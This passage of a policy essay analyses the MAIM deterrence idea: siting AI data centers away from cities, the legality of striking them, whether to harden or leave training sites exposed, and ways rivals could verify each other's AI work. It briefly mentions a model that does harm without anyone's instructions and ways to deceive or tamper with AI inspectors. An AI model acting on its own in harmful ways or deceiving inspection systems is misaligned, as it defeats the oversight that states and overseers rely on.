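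In June 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, proposed that if the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States would fire at Soviet military forces rather than cities, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy the cities later. McNamara said this would give an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities too.

McNamara soon played down the "no cities" idea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011) describes public fears that a limited war would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. According to Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power* (1993), the British and French governments were furious because they thought he wanted to end their independent control of their nuclear forces. The worst problem, in her account, was that he seemed to be planning a first strike. A plan to destroy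 Soviet missiles works best before the Soviets have launched them. McNamara turned to "assured destruction", the threat to destroy Soviet society in retaliation, although the Pentagon kept planning for smaller nuclear wars.

Building data centers away from cities raises the same worry as McNamara's proposal, that a war that spares cities is easier to start. But remote siting has an advantage over his proposal, because a rival can check where a data center is instead of having to trust a promise about targets.

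### Fewer deaths per attack, but perhaps more attacks

A missile strike on a data center in the desert might kill only the staff on duty, but a missile that missed a data center in a suburb could hit an apartment block. With fewer deaths, the victim's government would face less public pressure for revenge. Radar crews who saw a missile heading for empty land would also have less reason to think a city was the target. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes the aim as building data centers where rivals could target them "without civilian casualties".

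But the prospect of killing civilians also holds attackers back. President Trump said he called off the June 2019 air strikes on Iran after hearing that about 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it was running because a later attack would have spread radioactivity over Baghdad, and that no Israeli government could have ordered such an attack. Both leaders had reasons to present themselves as humane, and no one seems to have measured how much a target's location affects the decision to attack it, but these cases suggest that the effect is real.

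An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Let a be the chance that a rival attacks a data center in the next decade, s the deaths from the attack itself, w the chance that the attack leads to war, and D the deaths in that war. Then:

expected deaths = a × (s + w × D)

| | Near a city | Remote, attack slightly more likely | Remote, attack much more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
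| Chance of an attack (a) | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Deaths from the attack itself (s) | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the attack leads to war (w) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Deaths in the war (D) | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Expected deaths | 1,025 | 601 | 1,503 |

Moving the data center away from the city reduces expected deaths if it raises the chance of an attack from 5% to 6%, but increases them if it raises the chance to 15%. Expected deaths are the same in either location if the move raises the chance to about 10%.

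Almost all the expected deaths come from the war. Counting only deaths from the attack itself gives an expected 25 near the city and no more than 3 at the remote site, which wrongly suggests that moving is safer in both cases. Remote siting makes war less likely only if it lowers the risk of war per attack by a larger factor than it raises the number of attacks. The example assumes that it halves this risk, which may be too optimistic. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer civilians, which would calm a government that wants revenge for their deaths but not one that retaliates because it has lost its best AI project.

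Supporters of MAIM could reply that the threat is meant to be easy to carry out, because a believable threat discourages dangerous projects. The 5% chance of an attack might be the product of a 20% chance that a state starts such a project and a 25% chance that its rival then attacks. If remote siting doubled the 25% to 50%, attacks would still become rarer as long as it also cut the 20% to less than 10%. This is possible, but it doesn't help a state whose harmless data center sets off a false alarm, because that state has no dangerous project to give up. Remote siting also removes one of its rival's reasons not to bomb the data center.

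### Where the largest sites are

Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* finds that 87% of operating American data centers are in urban areas, and that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. But 67% of planned data centers are in rural areas. These figures cover data centers of every kind, most of them much too small to train a leading AI model.

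The largest AI sites are more varied. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the power available for computing, except for Northern Virginia, where the figure is a rough total for data centers of all kinds. Populations are approximate.

| Location | Power for computing | People nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 610,000 in the city |
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 2,000 in the town, 100,000 in South Bend, about 15 miles away |
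| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 130,000 in the city |
| Huawei, Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 3.5 million in the municipality of Hohhot, which includes large rural areas |
| Northern Virginia, all data centers | Roughly 4,000 MW in 2024 | More than 6 million in greater Washington |

Epoch AI expects about 80% of the estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

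Northern Virginia would be the worst place for a strike because its data centers are among suburbs, close to the Pentagon and the White House. Texas has more large AI sites than Virginia, 15 to 7 by Epoch AI's count, and some of the next ones will be more isolated. A developer is building a 2,000-megawatt campus for OpenAI near Abilene in Shackelford County, a county of about 3,000 residents. The Stratos Project, described in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimum Viable Project Architecture* and planned for a rural valley in Utah, would use 9,000 megawatts, twice as much electricity as the whole state uses now.

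Since 2022, China has had a policy of moving computing away from its biggest cities. According to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), the "East Data, West Compute" plan sends AI training to places such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou, where power is cheap. But Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has nearly 2 million people and about 89 data centers, and Forkast reports that DeepSeek is planning a 1,000-megawatt project there.

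Governments also put nuclear missiles in remote regions. China has built missile silos in Gansu and Inner Mongolia. In 2025, companies announced plans for a 1,800-megawatt AI data center near Cheyenne, Wyoming. The city is next to the base that controls one of America's three Minuteman missile fields. If a missile were heading for that data center, American officers might think it was aimed at their nuclear forces. A government trying to prevent war should therefore keep data centers away from both cities and missile fields, and distance from missile fields may matter more.

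### What keeps data centers near cities

Electricity is the main constraint on building data centers away from cities. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) finds signs that new power plants come about three years after a county gets its first data center, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect at that point. Transmission lines and substations are mostly where people already live. A company can build its own power plant, but gas turbines are in short supply.

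Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data*, estimates that the United States has room for 24,000 to 78,000 megawatts of very large data centers in total. He looked for places with power lines, climate and terrain like those around existing sites, so his estimate reveals little about how much could be built in remote areas. It is also probably too low, because it starts from a current load of at most 5,000 megawatts, while Epoch AI counts 15,700 megawatts of computing capacity at the 99 sites it tracks, most of them American.

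Remote data centers in cold places need less cooling, but many large, empty areas of the American West are short of water, and Ma notes that a big data center can use millions of gallons a day. Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity.

Distance also delays data, but this matters little for a training run that lasts weeks. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a data center 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip. That delay could be a problem for a trading system or a robot. Brookings likewise finds that training is much less tied to location than services that answer users in real time.

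Staffing is harder during construction than afterwards. A finished data center employs between a few dozen and a few hundred people, but building one can take thousands, and a remote county may have nowhere to house them.

Local opposition could push data centers out of the suburbs, but it extends beyond them. Fortune (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which more than 70% of Americans opposed having a data center built near them, mostly because of water, energy use and electricity prices. Some counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centers, according to Brookings, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states. Some governors are also turning to new taxes on the energy that data centers use. Local opponents may have more influence than any strategist on where these potential missile targets are built, even though they object for other reasons.

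Companies have little reason to pay to build away from cities, since the benefit goes mostly to other people. A government could require remote sites in exchange for federal land or faster permits. The US Energy Department chose sites at Oak Ridge and Savannah River, beside nuclear weapons plants, which suggests that the government isn't yet choosing sites with this in mind.

Rules on where to build data centers could soon cover the most tempting targets, even if they applied only to new sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If this continues, the largest site in 2029 will have several times the capacity of today's largest.

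### How a remote attack could reach a city

An attacker could cut a data center's power instead of hitting the building. Hendrycks and colleagues list power plants as targets too, and a rural data center may share its power supply with a city hundreds of miles away. Bombing a large substation might be easier than wrecking dozens of computer halls, but it could also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

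American forces have often attacked power supplies in war. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin note that most histories of attacks on targets with both civilian and military uses begin with the 1991 bombing of Iraq's electrical system and bridges. The blackout shut down water and sewage treatment, which harmed people far from the bombing. Blackouts can kill in rich countries too. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, and state officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold.

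Even a precise strike on the data center could disturb the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia made about 60 data centers switch to backup power almost at once. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. They avoided a blackout, but a future attack could remove a much larger load from a weaker rural grid.

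A data center with its own power plant and no connection to the public grid would avoid most of this danger. Some companies are already building their own plants to save time. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that xAI installed gas turbines for its Memphis site just across the state border in Mississippi. The turbines are in Southaven, a city of about 55,000 people, so a strike on them would still hit a populated area. The Abilene site uses both its own gas plant and the public grid, according to Epoch AI.

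### When is a data center a lawful target?

The UN Charter permits a peacetime attack only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and most international lawyers reject self-defense against a threat that is still years away. Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict also governs what each side may attack.

Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either civilian or a military objective, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data center becomes a military objective if its present or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A contract between the owner and an army isn't enough, because the building itself must serve the army. If the attacker is in doubt, it must presume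 that the building is civilian.

A site that runs an army's targeting software or stores its intelligence would usually meet this test, but having trained a military model in the past would not be enough. MAIM's main target, a laboratory that might one day build a superintelligence, fits the test poorly. Planned military use counts, but the military advantage from an attack can't be merely speculative, and the case for attacking such a laboratory rests mostly on a forecast. The law is therefore least permissive toward the attack that MAIM threatens, though a government that feared for its survival might ignore the law.

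Governments disagree about attacks on buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective, so an attacker needn't weigh the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that loss and must choose a more precise method, such as a cyberattack, if it would work as well. On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths outside the building, such as those of patients whose hospital loses a vital system. The attacker needn't consider disruption to a banking app unless it leads to physical harm.

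Remote siting makes an attack easier to justify under these rules, because there are fewer civilian deaths to weigh against the military gain. But the law also encourages remote siting. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states, where feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The United States hasn't joined that treaty, but in its military manual it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

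### Separating training from consumer services

States can also protect civilians by keeping military computing out of the data centers that civilians depend on. Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a separate data center for its defense ministry, so North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats it as an open question whether the law requires this physical separation.

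For MAIM, it would be more useful to separate AI development from services for the public. If a company trained its models in a remote building used for nothing else, a strike there wouldn't interrupt banks or hospitals. Rivals would also have less reason to suspect the data centers that serve consumers. China's plan already works roughly this way, with training in the west and services that need quick responses in the east.

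Like distance, putting AI training in its own buildings would give an attacker fewer reasons to hesitate. A building that only trains advanced AI is a clearer target than one that also runs hospital records. Separation is also expensive, because companies save money by switching the same chips between training and serving customers. The Colossus 2 data center serves its owner, SpaceXAI, as well as Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

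An intelligence recursion would make the separation harder to maintain, because the recursion could run on the same machines as a public chatbot. To protect consumer sites, a company would have to keep both training and AI research out of them, and convince its rivals that it had done so.

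## Should data centers be left vulnerable or be protected?

Remote sites and separate buildings would limit the harm from an attack on an AI project but would not stop the attack from working. Strategists disagree about whether such attacks should be able to succeed, though both sides think they are applying the lesson of the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay open to attack and favor "formal understandings" between governments not to fortify them. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no rival could expect to disable it.

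### What the missile-defense treaty limited

Hendrycks and colleagues use the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as their model. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, each country could still defend two places, its capital and one missile field, with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut the limit to one place each. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota, but shut the system down a few months after activating it in 1975 because it cost too much for the little protection it gave.

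The case for limiting defenses goes back to the 1960s. In late 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* advised against trying to protect American cities from a large Soviet attack. McNamara thought each country needed to be able to destroy the other in retaliation, so Moscow would respond to American defenses by building more missiles, leaving the United States no safer. He explained this to Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021).

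Defenses could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side can shoot down 100. Its defenses would be almost useless against a full attack. But if it struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's missiles, it could stop the remaining 100. That would give it a reason to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, would have a reason to strike even sooner.

McNamara did not object to all protection, however. His memorandum suggests that a limited system, costing about $4 billion, might be worthwhile, partly because it could save 200 to 300 American missiles in a heavy Soviet attack. The United States could then retaliate with those missiles, which would help deter Moscow from attacking. The treaty likewise left nearly all cities exposed but allowed defenses at a missile field.

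In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, and it did the following June. He argued that the United States and Russia no longer needed to base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other, and that the treaty prevented the United States from building defenses against terrorists and "rogue states". An agreement to leave data centers vulnerable could fail for the same reason, because AI companies also have enemies who would not have signed it. McNamara's prediction about defenses was fairly accurate. In 2018 President Putin presented new Russian weapons, including a hypersonic glider designed to evade missile defenses, as a response to the American withdrawal.

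### Can a government protect a data center?

Hendrycks and colleagues think fortification would fail even without an agreement. They argue that nothing can currently protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles, so a government would have to put its project deep underground. That could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small one there. Later expanding the site to hold ten times as many chips would be close to impossible. A rival could also recruit insiders, hack the machines, sabotage the site during construction, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

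The growth of AI makes the delay matter more. If the record power capacity of a single site kept doubling every ten months, and an underground site took three years longer to build than an ordinary one, the record would grow about twelvefold during the delay.

These are good reasons to think that no government could make a project invulnerable, but weaker reasons to leave it exposed, because cheaper measures could still stop some attacks. Iran hit Amazon's data centers with drones, which are much easier to shoot down than hypersonic missiles. Spare transformers would shorten the recovery from an attack on the power supply. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that if an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success makes it worth trying. Imperfect defenses may therefore discourage an attack by making it more expensive.

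Mueller also sees drawbacks in protection. For most of it, the defender has to spend money and slow its research in advance, whether or not an attack ever comes. An attacker can then look for whatever is left unprotected. McNamara had a similar complaint about defending cities one by one, because the defender has to decide beforehand where to put its interceptors and the attacker can concentrate on any target.

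### Resilient Equilibrium

In February 2026, Mazarr proposed an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would reassure each other, including by pledging not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would make itself harder to hurt. It would protect data centers through concealment, dispersal, active defenses, hardening and spare capacity, and prepare the rest of society through much better cybersecurity, public training, and plans for running essential services when some of their systems have failed.

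The broader measures would be useful even if no government ever attacked a data center. Mazarr expects advanced AI to cause a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist with a new pathogen or a model that does harm without anyone's instructions. Destroying a rival's data centers would not remove these dangers.

Mazarr also argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his view, nuclear peace depended on each side's secure second strike, not on a constant threat to attack first. American policy at the time mostly supports him. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, described forces that could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. They included the Minuteman silos and 41 missile submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any time. Mazarr accepts that both sides also toyed with first-strike weapons.

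But Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the treaty preserved vulnerability. The Cold War balance combined exposed cities with protected missiles, and each proposal copies one half of it. A laboratory close to superintelligence isn't much like either, because a city threatens no one and a missile that survives an attack can deter another attack. Protecting such a laboratory would not reassure a rival, because a superintelligence might take away the rival's ability to retaliate, which is also why missile defenses seemed dangerous.

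Mazarr largely avoids this problem because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. If he is right, a government could harden its data centers without greatly alarming a rival. But if a recursion could produce a strategic monopoly within months, hardening them might remove the rival's last chance to prevent one.

### AGI Rideout

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making American AI more resilient, along with developing ways to quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. If a Chinese AI found a way to track submarines, for instance, the United States might need new decoys before China could use the discovery. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

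Rideout depends less on China's cooperation than the other two plans do. MAIM requires both sides to recognize the threat of sabotage, and Resilient Equilibrium includes mutual pledges, but a country can prepare Rideout's countermeasures by itself.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report (2026)*, an anonymous blog review, Frelinger and Mueller reject large preventive attacks on AI infrastructure, propose a new agency to respond to AI threats and a new intelligence center for AI, and call their strategy relatively cheap. The reviewer doubts that it would be cheap, given the cost of dispersal, spare capacity and new agencies.

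The reviewer also thinks Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves, because they criticize MAIM for assuming that a state could tell when its rival was close to AGI, but expect their intelligence center to notice dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. Noticing dangerous uses does seem easier, though, since an army usually has to build and test a new weapon, and spies and satellites can detect some of that.

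A more serious objection is that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to ride out. If a countermeasure takes three years to develop and a rival's research speeds up tenfold, the rival would make what would have been thirty years of progress at the old pace before the countermeasure was ready. Its real advantage would be smaller, because it would still need time to manufacture any new weapon. Even so, Rideout looks much more promising if AI advances slowly.

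### Attacks before the defenses are ready

Defenses take time to build, and a rival can watch many of them going up. The anonymous reviewer warns that Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a similar conclusion about a state that fortified its data centers and refused inspection. Even a rival unsure of the defenses' purpose might decide to attack before they were finished.

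In the earlier example with invented numbers, everything the two states were competing for was worth 10, an attack always meant a loss of 1, and a nuclear war would mean a further loss of 100. Suppose the rival now sees a 30% chance that a project will become dangerous and the rival will lose all 10. An attack today has an 80% chance of ending the project for good, but defenses will lower that chance. The rival can attack now, or wait and attack only if the project proves dangerous.

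| Chance that an attack works once the defenses are ready | Attacking at once is better than waiting if the chance of nuclear war is below | Attacking later, if the project proves dangerous, pays if the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no defenses) | never better | 7% |
| 60% | never better | 5% |
| 40% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 1% |

Without defenses, the rival does better to wait, because an attack will work just as well later and may turn out to be unnecessary. If strong defenses are coming, waiting is worth much less. Attacking at once is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10, or 2.4, minus what the rival loses by attacking, so it can be worthwhile even though the project is probably harmless. Weaker defenses, which lower the chance of success only to 60%, make a later attack less attractive without making it better to attack early.

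The example therefore favors modest defenses over ambitious ones. But in the example, the rival knows how strong the defenses will be. If the rival expected a bunker, modest defenses could provoke the same attack as a bunker would.

Concealment is riskier than hardening because it leaves the rival with worse intelligence, and it would also make inspections harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that has started to hide its most advanced AI work. Its rival wrongly concludes that the work is happening in a particular data center and considers firing missiles at it. Such an attack would risk nuclear war without affecting the project. Dispersal is less likely to cause this mistake, as long as the rival knows where the sites are and what they are for.

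### The dangers of staying exposed

For now, a state that loses its data centers can still strike back with missiles and hackers, which weakens the case for attacking first. That will change as AI systems take over more hacking, intelligence and military planning, because an attack on data centers would then weaken the victim's ability to retaliate. Leaving data centers exposed would then give both sides a reason to strike first, as leaving missiles exposed does.

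An agreement not to fortify data centers would also probably leave China's AI industry easier to cripple than America's, because China has far less computing power. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was easier to accept because a nuclear war would have destroyed both the United States and the Soviet Union.

Deliberately leaving data centers vulnerable would be hard. Private companies own most American data centers and have to protect them from criminals and competitors. A security flaw that lets in Chinese intelligence may also let in a ransomware gang. Mueller notes that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter misbehavior, so a few security gaps would not be enough.

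Weak security would also endanger businesses outside the AI industry. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) warns that other sectors depend on models from a handful of providers, and that a vulnerability in one model can spread to software built on it. The group wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, and Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards. Those standards would conflict with a promise to leave AI projects open to attack, unless the promise covered only some projects or some kinds of attack.

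### Protecting models and services but not giant training sites

A possible compromise is to protect model weights and civilian services but leave the largest training sites exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues already accept part of this. They want strict security to keep model weights from terrorists, and they want rivals to spare data centers that only serve consumers. Mueller thinks many resilience measures pose little or no threat to other countries. For example, helping a hospital keep working when a data center fails doesn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence.

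RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that would run trained models while protecting them from theft and tampering by foreign states, and finds that proven technology is good enough to build them today. These data centers would divide their computers into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. RAND recommends such data centers for national security and emergency response.

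But better security for models would also make the mildest kinds of sabotage harder, which could push rivals toward force. Barnett and Scher leave open whether security at AGI projects will allow a standoff based on sabotage at all.

The secure buildings could also house a recursion, the activity that rivals fear most. The AI researchers in a recursion would be trained models, which these buildings are meant to run. A government could therefore start a recursion in a network of secure sites that it had officially built to run AI for hospitals and emergency services.

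A limit on the size of protected sites would reduce this danger, much as the 1972 treaty limited interceptors instead of banning them. Suppose each country could give this level of protection to 100 megawatts of computing. That would cover 8% of the capacity of Colossus 2 but 59% of the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger. U.S. officials might complain that the limit favored China, and Chinese officials could reply that the United States had far more computing power outside the protected sites.

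Rivals could check each other's physical defenses more easily than digital ones. Satellites could see the large radars that a Cold War missile defense needed, and today they can see an air-defense battery next to a data center, but not a data diode or better software. Companies would also resist any rule that left their training runs open to hackers. The most practical agreement would probably ban bunkers and missile defenses at the largest training sites but not limit cybersecurity. Rivals could then threaten those sites mainly with missiles, which is the unstable standoff that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about.

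## What could rivals show each other to make sabotage less tempting?

Whatever rivals agree about protecting data centers, each will still want to know what the other is doing inside them. If a government can confirm that a rival uses a data center only to answer customers' questions, it has no reason to attack that data center. Better information would also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, about 85% of alarms were false. If alarms went off in only 0.5% of harmless months instead of 5%, that share would fall to about 35%.

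Transparency would also make a secret sprint harder. A government that had declared its data centers would have to build others, and find chips and electricity for them, without anyone noticing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the inspections Iran had already accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty made its nuclear work much harder to hide.

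### Open Skies

Hendrycks and colleagues compare inspections of AI projects to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military forces. President Eisenhower proposed such flights to the Soviet Union in 1955, before either country had spy satellites. Moscow refused because it considered the flights espionage and thought the United States had more to gain, according to *The Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2021), a note for the US Congress. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. By then both countries had satellites, so the flights would reveal little new. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002.

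The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* describes how the treaty's observation flights worked. The visiting country gave at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived and submitted a flight plan at least a day before the flight. The host could request changes for safety or logistical reasons but could not declare any area off-limits. The host received a copy of all the data, and other members could buy one. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus under a shared quota, while Portugal had to accept only two.

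The treaty also limited what visitors could learn. Their cameras could distinguish details down to about 30 centimeters, enough to recognize a fighter aircraft but not to study its electronics. The host's officials joined the flight, and 72 hours' notice gave the host time to suspend sensitive exercises. The same notice would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, because a laboratory could pause a training run much faster than that, though it could not hide a large data center.

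Governments could discuss Open Skies photographs openly, unlike the better ones from satellites, whose abilities they usually keep secret. *Turbulence in arms control*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, counts 22 flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that the flights gave smaller European countries without satellites an independent source of information.

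Members flew more than 1,500 missions between 2002 and 2019, but the treaty lost its two most important members as relations got worse. Russia restricted flights over Moscow, Kaliningrad and the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded by limiting flights over Hawaii and withdrawing access to two air bases. It also accused Russia of using the photographs to plan possible strikes on critical infrastructure, and left in November 2020. Russia left thirteen months later, after the remaining members refused to promise not to share data with Washington. Although flights could show where Russia's army was, they did not remove the government's reasons for using it, and Russia invaded Ukraine two months after leaving.

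### From counting chips to checking what they compute

Aerial photographs can show a data center but not the training runs inside it. AI rivals would therefore need several kinds of transparency, of which the most useful are currently the least developed.

| Measure | What it reveals | How a state could cheat | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of sites and chips | Where large data centers are, what they contain and what they are for | Leave out sites, or buy chips through front companies | Could begin as soon as governments agree |
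| Satellite and power monitoring | Construction, heat and electricity use | Use existing buildings, or divide the work among small sites | Satellites are in use, but power readings are an uncertain guide to what chips are doing |
| Chip tracking | Roughly where each chip is | Tamper with chips, or use chips that have no tracking | Demonstrated, but not as part of an agreement between rivals |
| On-site inspection | The number, type and wiring of the chips | Swap equipment before a visit, or build hidden rooms | Familiar from nuclear agreements, but untried between AI rivals |
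| Checks on computation | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Falsify records, or disguise the work | Designs and early development |
| AI inspectors | Ideally, only whether the site complies | Show the AI false code, or tamper with it | Speculative |

A rival could check declarations against the records of data center suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests comparing buildings with their plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms containing undeclared computers. But sales records can be misleading. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

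Infrared images can help find an undeclared data center, because its computers give off heat. Power use may also help distinguish training from serving customers, since customer demand tends to rise and fall during the day. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that checks become difficult when a data center mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

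A server can track a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at a limited speed, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

In May 2025, eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced chips to include location verification before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that the bill would not allow remote off-switches. Chip companies have still been unenthusiastic, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The same article describes vendors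 openly selling restricted H100s at a market in Shenzhen.

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers rather than to reassure China. It would not cover Huawei's chips or give Beijing any information about data centers in Texas. An agreement between the United States and China would need a system that tracks both countries' chips and that neither side could secretly control.

On-site inspection could begin with inspectors from both countries watching a data center's gates and using cameras to make sure that nobody adds, removes or modifies chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that joint monitoring of the gates could be ready in less than two years, largely because data centers already have fences and cameras.

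Inspectors can confirm that chips are present without knowing what they are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes slowing the connections between chips, because training a large model requires them to exchange data constantly, while many services for customers require much less exchange. If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

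Slower connections would hinder the training of a new model but might not stop the rest of an intelligence recursion, because already trained models could write code and plan experiments on chips that met the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to look for automated research as well as training.

Researchers are working on more detailed checks. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes equipment that could be added to existing data centers to record enough evidence to identify every piece of AI work. On LessWrong, one reader of the draft replied that an early version only needs to produce a warning. That would be easier to build, but if nobody can investigate the warning further, it could be another false alarm.

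Another design, the "Glass Perimeter" in *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, is at an early stage and would split the light signals entering and leaving a building so that both countries received a copy. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a well-funded team to attack such systems and publish the failures. Amodo works in this field and may benefit from more spending on it, but the advice is sensible because a rival's engineers would look for the same failures and keep them secret.

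Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would read a laboratory's code and commands on-site, then report only whether it was creating dangerous new models. A human inspector might remember or leak other secrets. Lawfare describes a related cryptographic method, in which a state runs agreed code on its private data and its rival can verify the result without seeing the data. Neither method proves that the state has shown everything, because an accurate report on one data center reveals nothing about another that the inspector never saw. Both governments would also have to believe that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

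### Why inspection can make a country less safe

Arms races are expensive, so agreed limits could often leave both rivals better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree on such limits because an agreement has to meet two requirements that can conflict. It must be transparent enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

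They express the first requirement roughly like this:

d × [f + t × (1 − f)] × S ≥ d × f × G − k

Here f is the chance that a cheater gets the forbidden weapon in one period, and t is the chance that monitoring catches a cheater that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater could lose when the agreement ends, G is how much better off it would be getting the weapon than getting caught, k is the cost of trying, and d is the discount factor.

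Suppose d is 0.9, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. If a cheater has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must have at least a 16% chance of catching it. If the cheater's chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 43%. A fast recursion would increase both f and G, so an agreement to prevent one would need unusually good monitoring.

Better monitoring usually requires more access, and access can reveal military secrets. Rivals can't make an agreement that needs more openness than is safe. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

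Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Inspectors wanted to visit palaces where he lived and question the office that protected him, which had also hidden his weapons. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

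If a state refused inspection and fortified its data centers, Hendrycks and Khoja would read its intentions from the refusal. Iraq shows how dangerous this can be. A government may refuse inspection to protect other secrets, and a rival that is already suspicious will probably assume the worst.

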